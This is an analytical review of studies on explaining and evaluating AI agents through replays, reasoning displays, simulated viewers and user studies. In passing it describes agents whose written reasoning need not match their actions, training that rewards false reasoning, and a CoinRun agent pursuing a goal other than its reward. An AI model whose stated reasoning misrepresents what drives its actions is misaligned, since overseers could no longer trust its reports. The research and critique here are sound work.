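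The written reasoning in the display is easy to mistake for the explanation that replays of game agents lack. It shows what information the agent mentioned, although Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the viewer makes it possible to examine what information the agent used. The game executes only the action named at the end of the model's reply, and the harness does not check that this action follows from the reasoning, so a model could argue for braking and then drive on.

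Training doesn't guarantee a match either. For the experiment that trained one model on 100 games, the researchers used a method that compares several attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average return of the group

Here Rᵢ is the return of attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model wrote. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which applies to every word of its reasoning and actions. If the model wrote that a key was on the left, walked right, and found it there, training would encourage the false statement along with the correct move.

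The reasoning can still influence the action, because the model chooses the action after writing the reasoning and with that text in view. A developer could test this by editing the text. In GlyphBench, the same random seed and the same actions reproduce an episode exactly, so a developer can return to any decision, replace "the road is icy" with "the road is dry", and have the model choose again. Because the model's choices can vary, the test would need many repetitions with and without the edit. If the model braked equally often in both cases, the sentence about ice probably did not cause the braking.

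Creus Castanyer and colleagues illustrate the viewer with the last decision of one successful episode. They report that a larger model needed an average of 23.9 turns per episode, compared with 72.8 for a smaller one, and suggest that the smaller model spends longer repeating unproductive actions. They recommend the viewer for examining this, but they don't report how often such repetition occurred in the replays.

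### Searching millions of steps

Reading transcripts one at a time is impractical for a company whose agents run all day. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from a security company, describes a system for sorting and searching millions of recorded steps, each of which is a message, a use of a tool, or the tool's response. The system converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar steps with a standard clustering algorithm, and has a language model name each group based on a small sample of its steps. According to Dar, other products, including Docent from the research organisation Transluce, have language models read all the transcripts or a sample of them, which costs far more at this scale.

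Developers can also search the full text, for instance to count how often a tool returned a certain error. Once they have fixed a fault, they can save the search as a check that fails if the pattern comes back.

The groups are less reliable for finding rare faults. Suppose a group contains 12 steps in which an agent deleted the wrong file, along with about 10,000 harmless file operations. If the language model names the group from a random sample of 20 steps, the chance that the sample includes any of the 12 is about 2.4%. The group would probably get a harmless name, and developers would have no reason to open it. A text search could find those steps, but only if someone thought to look for deletions.

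Dar warns that Taxi depends on its groups being correct and that long texts are hard to group well. The report's main text gives no figures for how accurate the groups are and no test of whether the groups help developers find more faults.

### Rerunning a coding session with other agents

Many developers choose between agents on the market rather than training their own. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) lets people see how other coding agents would have handled part of their own work. A new agent starts from a point in a recorded session and does the work again, so this is a rerun, though the paper uses the term "replay".

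A user's recorded messages respond to what the original agent did, so they may not fit what a new agent does. For example, a complaint that the agent saved its changes too early makes no sense if the new agent waited. Kim and colleagues therefore use language models to extract from the recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to ask for it. After each turn by the new agent, a simulated user checks which requests the agent has met and which have become relevant, then writes a reply in the real user's style.

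In one recorded session, a user asked for a small change to a program, had a second agent review it, and then asked for a hint the review had suggested. In one rerun, the new agent reviewed its own work and didn't suggest the hint, so the simulated user never asked for it. In another rerun with the same agent, the review suggested something similar, and the simulated user asked for it.

Kim and colleagues tested the simulated user on 89 sessions. A language model rated the similarity of its replies to the real user's at 53 out of 100, slightly above the 51 for a simulator that was given the user's actual messages. The researchers also used the simulated user to compare agents told to avoid actions the real user had objected to with agents told to repeat them. The agents told to avoid those actions won 66% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But in 52% of the reruns the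 researchers examined, the simulated user asked for work the real user had never requested.

In the user study, 16 people who use coding agents each provided one of their own sessions. They predicted how three named agents would rank, read the three reruns side by side with the names hidden, and then ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. Fifteen agreed that they had learned something about the agents, and fourteen that it would help them decide how to use coding agents.

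However, Kim and colleagues don't compare the new rankings with any independent measure, such as whether each agent's code worked. In a separate experiment, they ranked five models on 58 other tasks, and their ranking agreed well with a public one based on real users' sessions. That agreement supports their automatic scoring method, but it doesn't show that the 16 participants judged the agents correctly.

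The number of changes doesn't settle this either. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the second ranking had no connection to the first, about 13 of the 16 people would change their ranking and about 11 would change their first choice. In the study, 14 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. The participants' predictions therefore had little or nothing to do with their later rankings. That could be because the predictions were poor and the reruns corrected them, or because the new rankings depended largely on luck.

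Luck could easily have affected the comparisons, because each participant saw only one rerun per agent, and the hint in the earlier example appeared in one rerun but not in another. The reruns were also artificial, lasting at most three turns in a copy of the project without a network connection or the additional software it normally needed. Participants read summaries of each turn unless they asked for the full text. GPT-6 Luna, the language model that wrote the summaries, was also one of the agents that nine of the participants were comparing.

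The wording of the question also changed. Participants first predicted which agent would handle the session best, and later said which one they would rather have had. One participant preferred an agent because it listened instead of proposing its own ideas, which is a good reason to choose an agent but not a judgement of how well it codes.

These limits matter because participants planned to act on what they had seen. Twelve of them concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough, the most common lesson, and five said they would start with a smaller model in future. They may be right, and they would save money, but a weaker model's mistakes might not show up until someone runs the finished program. To check the rankings, Kim and colleagues could have each agent complete the same work several times, test the resulting code, and see whether the participants' second ranking matches the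 test results better than their first.

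## Testing summaries on a model of the viewer

User studies are slow, and each one covers only a few agents and clips. A computational study like IxDRL's is quicker but doesn't involve viewers. If a program could predict what a viewer would conclude from a summary, a developer could use it to test thousands of summaries and keep the best.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) simulate a viewer, whereas the simulated user in SWE-WhatIf makes requests. The simulated viewer sees what an agent does in some states and predicts what it would do in others. The aim is to find the summary that lets the viewer reconstruct the agent's policy most accurately. They then gave people the same kind of prediction task, so their results show how far the simulation can be trusted.

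### A copier and a planner in a corridor

Lage and colleagues built two simulated viewers because psychologists have evidence that people predict behaviour in more than one way. The first uses imitation learning to predict that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The second uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's reward from its behaviour, then predicts its actions by computing the best way to collect that reward.

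For example, an agent might be in a corridor of seven squares, the fifth blue and the rest white. The agent can move left, move right or stop. The summary shows what it does on four of the squares.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (blue) | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in the summary | – | right | right | right | stop | – | – |
| Copier's prediction | right | – | – | – | – | right | right |
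| Planner's prediction | right | – | – | – | – | left | left |

The copier gives every pair of states a weight based on their similarity. In the gridworld experiments, the weight depends on the colours of a square and its neighbours. A state in the summary scores 1 for the action shown and 0 for every other action. Each remaining state's score for an action is the average of the other states' scores for that action, weighted by similarity. No example in the corridor moves left, so "left" scores 0 everywhere and the copier can't predict it.

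The planner assumes that each state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In the corridor, the weights w are simply what each colour is worth. Every step in the summary rules out some weights, because the agent's action a must be at least as good as any alternative a′:

w · [μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) counts how often the agent will be on each colour after taking action a, with later visits counting for less. Moving right from square 4 puts the agent on blue two steps sooner than moving left and coming back, so moving right makes sense only if blue is worth at least as much as white. The planner therefore predicts that the agent will head for the blue square, moving left from squares 6 and 7.

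The four examples fit two possible agents, and a different viewer is right about each. If the agent has learned to reach the blue square from anywhere, the planner is right. But if it always started at the left end during training, it may have learned to move right on every white square, and then the copier is right.

The two viewers also need different summaries. One path to the blue square is enough for the planner, but the copier needs an example from the right-hand side. Lage and colleagues used a different selection method for each. For the copier, their program adds one example at a time, always the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions. For the planner, it looks for the smallest set of paths that rules out as many rewards as the whole policy does, then fills any remaining space with random paths.

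### Summaries for the wrong viewer

The researchers tested every combination of summary and simulated viewer in three tasks, with 75 repetitions of each. The first task was a 9 × 9 grid with squares of five colours, worth between −100 and 100 points. The second was a small Pac-Man maze with one pellet and one ghost. The third was an HIV simulator like the one in the PolicyExplainer study, with the same four treatment options.

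Each viewer generally predicted best from a summary made for it, and its accuracy could fall sharply with a summary made for another viewer. With the two gridworld summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the planner predicted 91% of the missing actions from its own summary and 20% from the copier's. The copier predicted 63% from its own and 24% from the planner's. In the HIV simulator, switching to the other viewer's summary reduced the planner's accuracy from 91% to 44%, but the copier's only from 89% to 76%.

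There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the planner did about as well with the copier's summary as with its own. In the HIV simulator, one of the planner's summaries led the copier to many wrong actions, yet the copier's reconstructed policy had nearly the same value as the agent's. A viewer can therefore be wrong about many of an agent's actions and still have a fair idea of how well it performs.

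### What people predicted

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary from either the gridworld or the HIV simulator, made for either the copier or the planner. The gridworld summaries contained 24 states and the HIV summaries 12. After a quiz and three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in nine states outside the summary, with the summary still in view. They then described how they had made their predictions. Each earned $1.50 plus up to $1 for accuracy.

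The table compares their answers with those of the simulated viewers on the same nine questions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in the HIV simulator and 20% in the gridworld.

| Task | Summary made for | Copier | Planner | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copier | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Planner | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld | Copier | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Gridworld | Planner | 11% | 100% | 37% |

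In the HIV simulator, people did significantly better with the copier's summary (p < 0.001). This fits how they described their approach, since 78% wrote that they had looked for similar cases and only one person described anything like inferring a goal.

The summaries made no significant difference in the gridworld (p = 0.24). In that task, 27% of people described working out a goal, such as reaching a blue square by the shortest path, and 15% described copying. The rest gave descriptions too vague to classify, and some admitted to guessing. Those who described a goal got 66% of their predictions right, and those who described copying got 27% right. But the people who described a goal may have paid more attention, so the difference isn't necessarily due to their method.

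The study's test favoured the simulated viewers because the researchers picked summaries and questions for which the two viewers strongly disagreed. In the HIV simulator, the right summary raised the copier's score by 13 percentage points across all the missing states but by 33 points on these nine questions.

### Three premises for skipping the user study

Lage and colleagues don't propose to do without user studies. Someone who wanted to replace them with a simulated viewer would need three premises:

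1. The simulated viewer infers what people infer from a summary.
2. It also does so in tasks where nobody has tested people.
3. Predicting an agent's actions measures whether someone can judge its competence.

The HIV results are some evidence that a simulated viewer infers what people infer. The copier correctly predicted an advantage for its own summary, but the predicted advantage was almost three times too large. In the gridworld, each simulated viewer predicted a very large advantage for its own summary, but people showed no advantage.

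A mixture of copiers and planners could in principle explain this, but it fits poorly with the results of the people who inferred a goal. If 46% of people had behaved exactly like the planner and the rest like the copier, both summaries would have led to about 52% accuracy. Those who inferred a goal should then have done far better with the planner's summary, because the simulated planner got all nine questions right with it and two right with the copier's, but they didn't. Only 20 people inferred a goal, and eight of them had seen the copier's summary, but a gap that large should still have been visible. They probably needed less evidence than the simulation, since a few arrows and some stops on blue squares are enough to suggest a goal.

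Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had already found that people draw conclusions a simulated planner does not. They tried to teach people a simulated car's driving style by showing examples of its behaviour. A planner that reasoned perfectly could identify the car's reward from one example, but that example taught people little. They then made the planner less exact in several ways and tested the resulting examples on people. With one version, people made significantly better predictions than with the exact planner (p = 0.025), but with most versions they did little better.

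The examples also misled people in a way none of these models had predicted. People who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it always merged in front, and did worse than if they had seen no merging. People's scores correlated strongly with how well the examples covered the car's different manoeuvres (r = 0.83), but not with the number of examples (r = 0.03). Huang and colleagues concluded that reward inference alone isn't a sufficient model of how people generalise. They could correct their selection method for this only because they had tested people.

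The claim about untested tasks has less support. The copier described most people in the HIV simulator, but in the gridworld the planner described more people than the copier did, so a developer with a new task wouldn't know which to use. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may copy more when a task is unfamiliar. The display may also matter. The researchers had disguised the names of the drugs and measurements, and one participant was unsure whether each bar was "good or bad". That makes a goal hard to infer, so with clearer labels some of the people who copied might have planned instead.

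*CoAX* (2026), which models how people use explanations of AI predictions, follows a safer order. The researchers studied people's reasoning strategies, modelled them, and checked the model in a second study before using it to test hypotheses. This can reduce the number of user studies, but it doesn't eliminate them.

Even a perfect simulation of people's predictions would not test the claim about competence. The icy-road car keeps driving on every straight and brakes at every bend. A viewer who notices this can predict all its actions correctly, including that it will keep driving on an icy straight, and still believe that it always reaches its destination. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the ability to predict an AI's decisions a minimal requirement for an explanation, and warns that this ability doesn't necessarily improve performance when people and AI work together.

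Viewers often know that ice is slippery, so correctly predicting that the car will drive on should be enough to make them expect a crash. A simulated viewer would need the same knowledge, and the copier has none. The planner assumes instead that the agent is good at getting what it is rewarded for. Given replays of the car repeatedly leaving the road on ice, it would tend to treat this weakness as a preference and infer that the car gained something by leaving the road there. Lage and colleagues couldn't have found this problem in their experiments, because they didn't give their agents any deliberate weaknesses or ask people how good the agents were.

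### Language models as simulated viewers

A language model used as the viewer already has background knowledge, such as that ice is slippery, and researchers don't have to decide in advance whether it should predict actions by copying or by planning. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) used one to evaluate explanations of simulated self-driving cars in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. They gave Claude 3.5 each explanation and had it choose a car's goal and next action from four options. Without an explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right. With the best explanations from the new method, it got up to 73% of each right, though with standard errors of about 10 percentage points.

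The researchers did not compare these answers with people's, leaving that to future work. The model's ratings may differ from people's, since it often rated explanations low for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may consider superfluous.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language-model judges with people, although the explanations came from language models rather than reinforcement-learning agents. Both groups saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two judges by about 15 and 31 percentage points on average, and that of the 28 people by about 2 points. A judge gave the same answer as people only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

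The explanations may have helped the judges partly by making them answer more often, because the judges, unlike the human participants, could decline to guess when they thought they had too little information. Still, a developer who relied on the judges would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped people.

It might be enough for a simulated viewer to rank explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees this for two explanations i and j:

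|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Here μ is people's average score with an explanation, and ε is the model's error in predicting that score. A model can be badly wrong about both scores and still rank the explanations correctly, as long as it is wrong by similar amounts. The copier in the HIV simulator doesn't meet this condition. It overestimated people's accuracy by 22 points with one summary and not at all with the other, while people's scores differed by 12 points. It got the order right only because its error widened the gap. In the gridworld, where people's scores differed by one point, almost any uneven error could reverse the order.

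Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five published user studies, none of them about reinforcement-learning agents. The average rank correlation with people's results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Chance could easily produce a high correlation in three of the studies, because they compared only three explanations each, and half of the six possible orders give a correlation of 0.5 or more. The best evidence comes from a study of teaching, where eight of the 14 models reproduced people's order exactly. Random orders would have matched in two or three cases. In the study where people used explanations to improve a model, two of the most capable models, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, had correlations of −0.5.

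Kenny and colleagues recommend such models for narrowing down the candidates before a study with people, and don't expect them to replace user testing. *ConSim* (2025), which also uses language models in place of users, makes the same recommendation. Using them this way seems sensible for summaries of agents too, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of language models and people as viewers of a reinforcement-learning agent's replays.

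Lage and colleagues' two tasks would make a good first test. A language model that resembled their participants would do better with the copier's summary in the HIV simulator and about equally well with both summaries in the gridworld. The original results may be in the model's training data, so the test would need new grids, new patients and a new group of people. It should also include an agent with a known weakness, to check whether the model and the people can each identify where that agent fails.

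## Goal identification in Ms. Pac-Man: accuracy against confidence

Simulated viewers can't yet replace people, but most papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents don't test their explanations on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers (22%) included a user study. Saulières's larger count found a similar share, 23%. According to Gyevnar and Towers, researchers who do recruit people often ask them only for ratings.

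Towers and colleagues asked 100 people to identify the goal a Ms. Pac-Man agent had learned to pursue and to rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers could mark the answers right or wrong.

### Measures for debugging and for teamwork

Gyevnar and Towers propose evaluating explanations used in debugging with objective measures, such as whether people can name the agent's goal or predict its next action. They also suggest harder tasks, such as predicting several actions in a row or the action the agent considers worst. Researchers can record how long people take on any of these tasks, although the times are very noisy.

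For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers propose different measures:

- the score that the person and the agent achieve together, though a good team may do well without any explanation;
- how often they get in each other's way, for example by attempting the same job or blocking each other's path, which is hard to measure;
- how long they take to finish.

In an illustrative game, a person controls a farming villager and the agent controls a soldier. If an explanation shows that the soldier is about to cross a bridge to meet an approaching skeleton, the villager can move closer to the soldier and keep farming. A useful explanation should therefore raise the team's final score.

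Goal identification suits reinforcement learning because training maximises reward over a whole episode, and a single action may reveal little about that.

### Four agents and four explanations

Towers and colleagues trained one agent for each of these goals:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for every ordinary pellet.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for every energy pill, and 1 for every ghost eaten while it is vulnerable.
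- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step without losing a life.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 points for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They included the last goal to check whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player.

The researchers took 20 game screens, five for each goal, and produced explanations of all four agents for every screen. They compared four kinds of explanation:

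- a video from a similar moment in the agent's training, showing what it did next;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps (reward decomposition, by contrast, splits expected reward by source);
- a sentence describing the agent's next action;
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

Participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people for studies, and received £5 each. They answered four questions with each kind of explanation by choosing among the four goals, which produced 400 answers for each kind. They rated their confidence in every answer. After each set of four questions, they also rated their overall confidence, how easy it had been to identify the goals, and how well the explanation had helped them understand.

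### Only the video worked for every goal

The last row of the table shows what to expect if 100 people guessed every answer.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least one right | People with three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

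The results for the saliency map almost exactly match guessing. Accuracy with the video was clearly better than guessing, but it ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-eating one slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers to 41). An agent that eats dots will also run over energy pills, so a short clip can easily fit both goals.

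The 69.3% also makes the video look more reliable than it was. People who had the video chose "energy pills and ghosts" at least 143 times, and about 69 of those answers were correct, so this choice was wrong more than half the time.

With the reward forecast, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life in 50.5% of cases and were close to chance on the other three goals. Only this agent ever receives negative rewards, so only its forecast shows negative numbers. A participant could pick the right answer from the minus signs without thinking about the game.

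The other forecasts also differ, but a reader has to know how each agent earns its reward to recognise the differences. The forecasts should show a steady 0.5 per step for the surviving agent, frequent rewards for the dot-eating agent, and occasional rewards for the ghost-eating agent. Many participants seem to have found even the minus signs hard to interpret, since about half of the answers for the agent with those signs were wrong.

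The clue also depends on how the researchers wrote the reward. If they had given the agent 10 points for dying and nothing otherwise, with later rewards discounted, it would still have learned to die quickly, but its forecast would have contained no negative numbers. The 50.5% is therefore weak evidence that reward forecasts help people recognise self-destructive agents in general.

With descriptions of the next action, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time and the other agents at roughly chance. Part of the higher accuracy came from a preference for answering "survive", which people chose in 144 of the 400 cases (36%). At that rate, they would have identified the surviving agent about 36% of the time even if they had ignored the explanations. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. This kind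 of preference can't raise average accuracy over all four goals, because it makes people miss the goals they rarely choose.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues propose that, for a given goal, the network relied on different parts of the screen than the participants thought mattered. That may be true, but if everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would have been wrong for all four goals about 32% of the time.

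### How accurate the confident answers were

The next table shows the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80% (5) | 31% (32) | 49% (92) | 56% (213) | 60% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56% (16) | 31% (72) | 33% (132) | 37% (149) | 35% (31) |
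| Next action | 56% (9) | 29% (42) | 29% (129) | 30% (172) | 21% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21% (14) | 17% (83) | 25% (115) | 24% (143) | 24% (45) |

The high figures in the "very unconfident" column come from very few answers, so it makes sense to combine the two lowest levels and the two highest. Accuracy with the video then rises with confidence, from 38% to 49% to 57%. If all the answers were independent, a gap as large as the one between 38% and 57% would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but each person gave four of the answers, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. A developer could give a little more weight to a confident answer based on the video, although 40% of the "very confident" answers were wrong.

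With the other three explanations, participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Across all three, participants were right in 28% of unconfident answers, 29% of neutral ones and 29% of confident ones. They were confident or very confident in 588 of these 1,200 answers, and 172 of the 588 were right. Viewers in the Frogger study likewise had little sense of which clips had misled them.

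Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose when people read about the next action. But when the levels are combined, accuracy falls only from 33% to 28%, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that confidence and accuracy had little to do with each other.

The overall ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were also a poor guide.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
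|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |

A developer who relied on the ratings would have correctly picked the video but ranked the forecast last, although it came second in accuracy. Participants also thought they understood the next-action description almost as well as the video, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the description. They may have been rating how easy the description was to understand, but a simple sentence such as "the agent moves left" fits almost any goal.

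Individual participants' ratings didn't reveal who had answered correctly either. This result is less certain, because four questions are too few to measure one person's ability. Someone who guesses will get at least two right 26% of the time, and someone who can identify half the goals will get no more than one right 31% of the time. Scores this noisy could hide a real link between ratings and ability. The averages in the table are more reliable because each comes from 100 people.

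### Hurried participants, imperfect agents and a missing control

Towers and colleagues would ask more questions per explanation and add attention checks if they repeated the study. Participants had to answer comprehension questions at the start and before each kind of explanation, but nothing later in the survey tested whether they were still reading carefully.

People who spent longer on the questions tended to score higher (r = 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but among 100 people, one this strong would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand studies. Some of the low accuracy may therefore be due to participants rushing rather than to bad explanations. Several people also wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them, so clearer instructions might have helped too.

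The agents were another source of error. They trained for 10 million steps and sometimes made moves that didn't serve their goals. If an agent that should be eating dots runs into a ghost, a viewer could reasonably conclude that it is trying to die. The study also used only one game and one agent per goal, so another set of agents might have been easier or harder to tell apart.

The study had no control group that watched unselected clips, which is its most important omission for anyone interested in replays. The best-performing explanation was a recording of the agent, chosen because it began at a similar moment. The results show that this recording was more useful than a sentence, a forecast or a saliency map, but they do not show that choosing a similar moment helped, since a random clip of the same length might have worked just as well.

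Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the next action could sometimes serve this purpose. By that standard, Towers and colleagues had a baseline, and the saliency map did not beat it. The description isn't a fair baseline for the video, though, because it covers only one of the many moves a video shows.

### Recognising a goal and judging competence

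Goal identification tests something different from the three competence judgements, which are how good an agent is, where it fails, and which of two agents is better. A participant can recognise that an agent is trying to eat dots without knowing how many it eats. Similarly, the icy-road car has the same goal on every road, so a viewer could identify that goal and never learn that the car crashes on ice.

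The answer key can also be wrong about the agent's goal, because it lists the reward the researchers used in training, and an agent may learn to pursue something else. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their CoinRun agent for reaching a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level. A viewer who said that this agent was heading for the far wall would have found its fault, but the answer wouldn't match the key. A multiple-choice test probably wouldn't include the wall as an option, because the researchers would have to suspect the fault first.

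*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) directly tested how well people judge an agent's competence. Participants corrected the moves of an agent in a grid world, where it earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a replacement from a set of agents trained in advance, and participants decided whether to accept it. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score on 18 fixed boards.

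The researchers varied what participants saw before they decided. One group saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group read only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted the new agent automatically. The Ms. Pac-Man study lacks a comparison like the random board.

Seeing the board with the largest difference significantly improved people's judgements, especially when the new agent was worse. This matters because participants tended to assume their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told them an update could make the agent worse.

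Showing users the most revealing board can still mislead them. Suppose the new agent scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 10 points less on the last. The new agent is better by about 0.4 points on average, but the demonstration would show the one board where it does worse. The system needs the scores to find this board, so it could display the average instead. With real users, it may not be able to do either, because it often won't have an exact measure of what they want.

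Solomon and colleagues also measured trust by having participants choose, at the end, whether they or the agent should play a round. Their bonus depended on the score, so handing the round to a bad agent would cost them money, unlike giving it a high trust rating.

### Eight experts and fifty readers of a decision tree

Two papers from 2026 show how much the choice of test affects what a user study can establish. In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), the human evidence is mainly experts' ratings. The tool explains an agent that plays MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, by drawing a graph of how the numbers of different units affect each other. For example, an arrow from the agent's barracks to its Ranged troops means that a statistical model trained on recorded games predicts more Ranged troops when there are more barracks and everything else stays the same.

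Eight experienced strategy-game players explored these graphs and rated them from 1 to 5. For graphs of single moments in the game, the average ratings were:

- 4.63 for helping them understand what the agent was doing, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for including enough information;
- 4.38 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate its moves and 4.75 for consistency with its strategy.

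The players didn't rate any other kind of explanation on these questions, so their ratings have no baseline. People who volunteer to try a new tool with its developers may rate almost anything highly.

The study also included a small objective test, in which players predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight answers right with the graphs and four of eight without them. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this evidence as exploratory. Each player worked under both conditions. If each answered one question per condition, four players did better with the graphs and none did worse, and a result this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

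The test may also have favoured the players with graphs. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy troops, and the graphs use arrows to show this kind of effect. The players without graphs could instead look back at earlier moments and see SHAP values.

One expert's comments suggest why high ratings need checking. The expert was puzzled that the agent's Heavy and Ranged troops each seemed to reduce the number of the other, but after the experimenter helped, accepted this as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In the graph for whole games, the arrows for both effects disappear when the researchers use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one to decide which effects are real. The trade-off may exist, but it is one of the graph's less certain links, and the expert's acceptance of it isn't further evidence.

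In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a task with correct answers. They trained decision trees to copy a Ms. Pac-Man agent, then asked participants to work out which action a tree would choose in four game states. They also recorded how long people took and asked them to rate their trust in the tree once, at the end.

The trees contain no ghosts or pellets. They use 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen, and nobody knows what each number represents. One question gave these values:

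1. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, which is below the threshold of 14,173.3, so the reader goes left.
2. Feature 4 is 765.0, below 2,304.7, so the reader goes left again.
3. Feature 2 is 6,187.5, below 6,694.6, which leads to action 7.

A person who had never heard of Pac-Man could answer this correctly, because the task tests whether people can follow a tree and doesn't require them to understand why the agent moves as it does. Qian and colleagues list the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

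The thresholds above come from an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The new paper's tree starts with a threshold of 0.81 and needs features that the questions don't list, so participants seem to have used the earlier tree. The researchers fitted that tree to only 36 selected points. They trained the new one on the agent's choices in 1,000 recorded episodes, and it scores almost exactly as well as the agent. If participants did use the earlier tree, the trust ratings don't apply to the tree whose performance the paper reports.

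Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but don't state the average accuracy or trust. They conclude that their method preserves comprehension and trust, but no group saw a different explanation or none at all. They also call the trust question a calibration task, but a single rating of one tree can't measure calibration, which means trusting a good agent more than a bad one. Huang and colleagues tested this with two highway policies.

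As with the icy-road car, someone can predict an agent's actions well and still misjudge its competence, and *ReShap* provides figures from trained agents. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action at every step, so anyone who noticed this could predict all its moves without an explanation. In LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, a decision tree chose the same action as one agent in 78% of states, and a simpler logistic regression model did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned 46% of the agent's return, while the simpler model earned 198%. A viewer who predicted the agent's actions as accurately as the tree did could likewise badly misjudge how well it lands.
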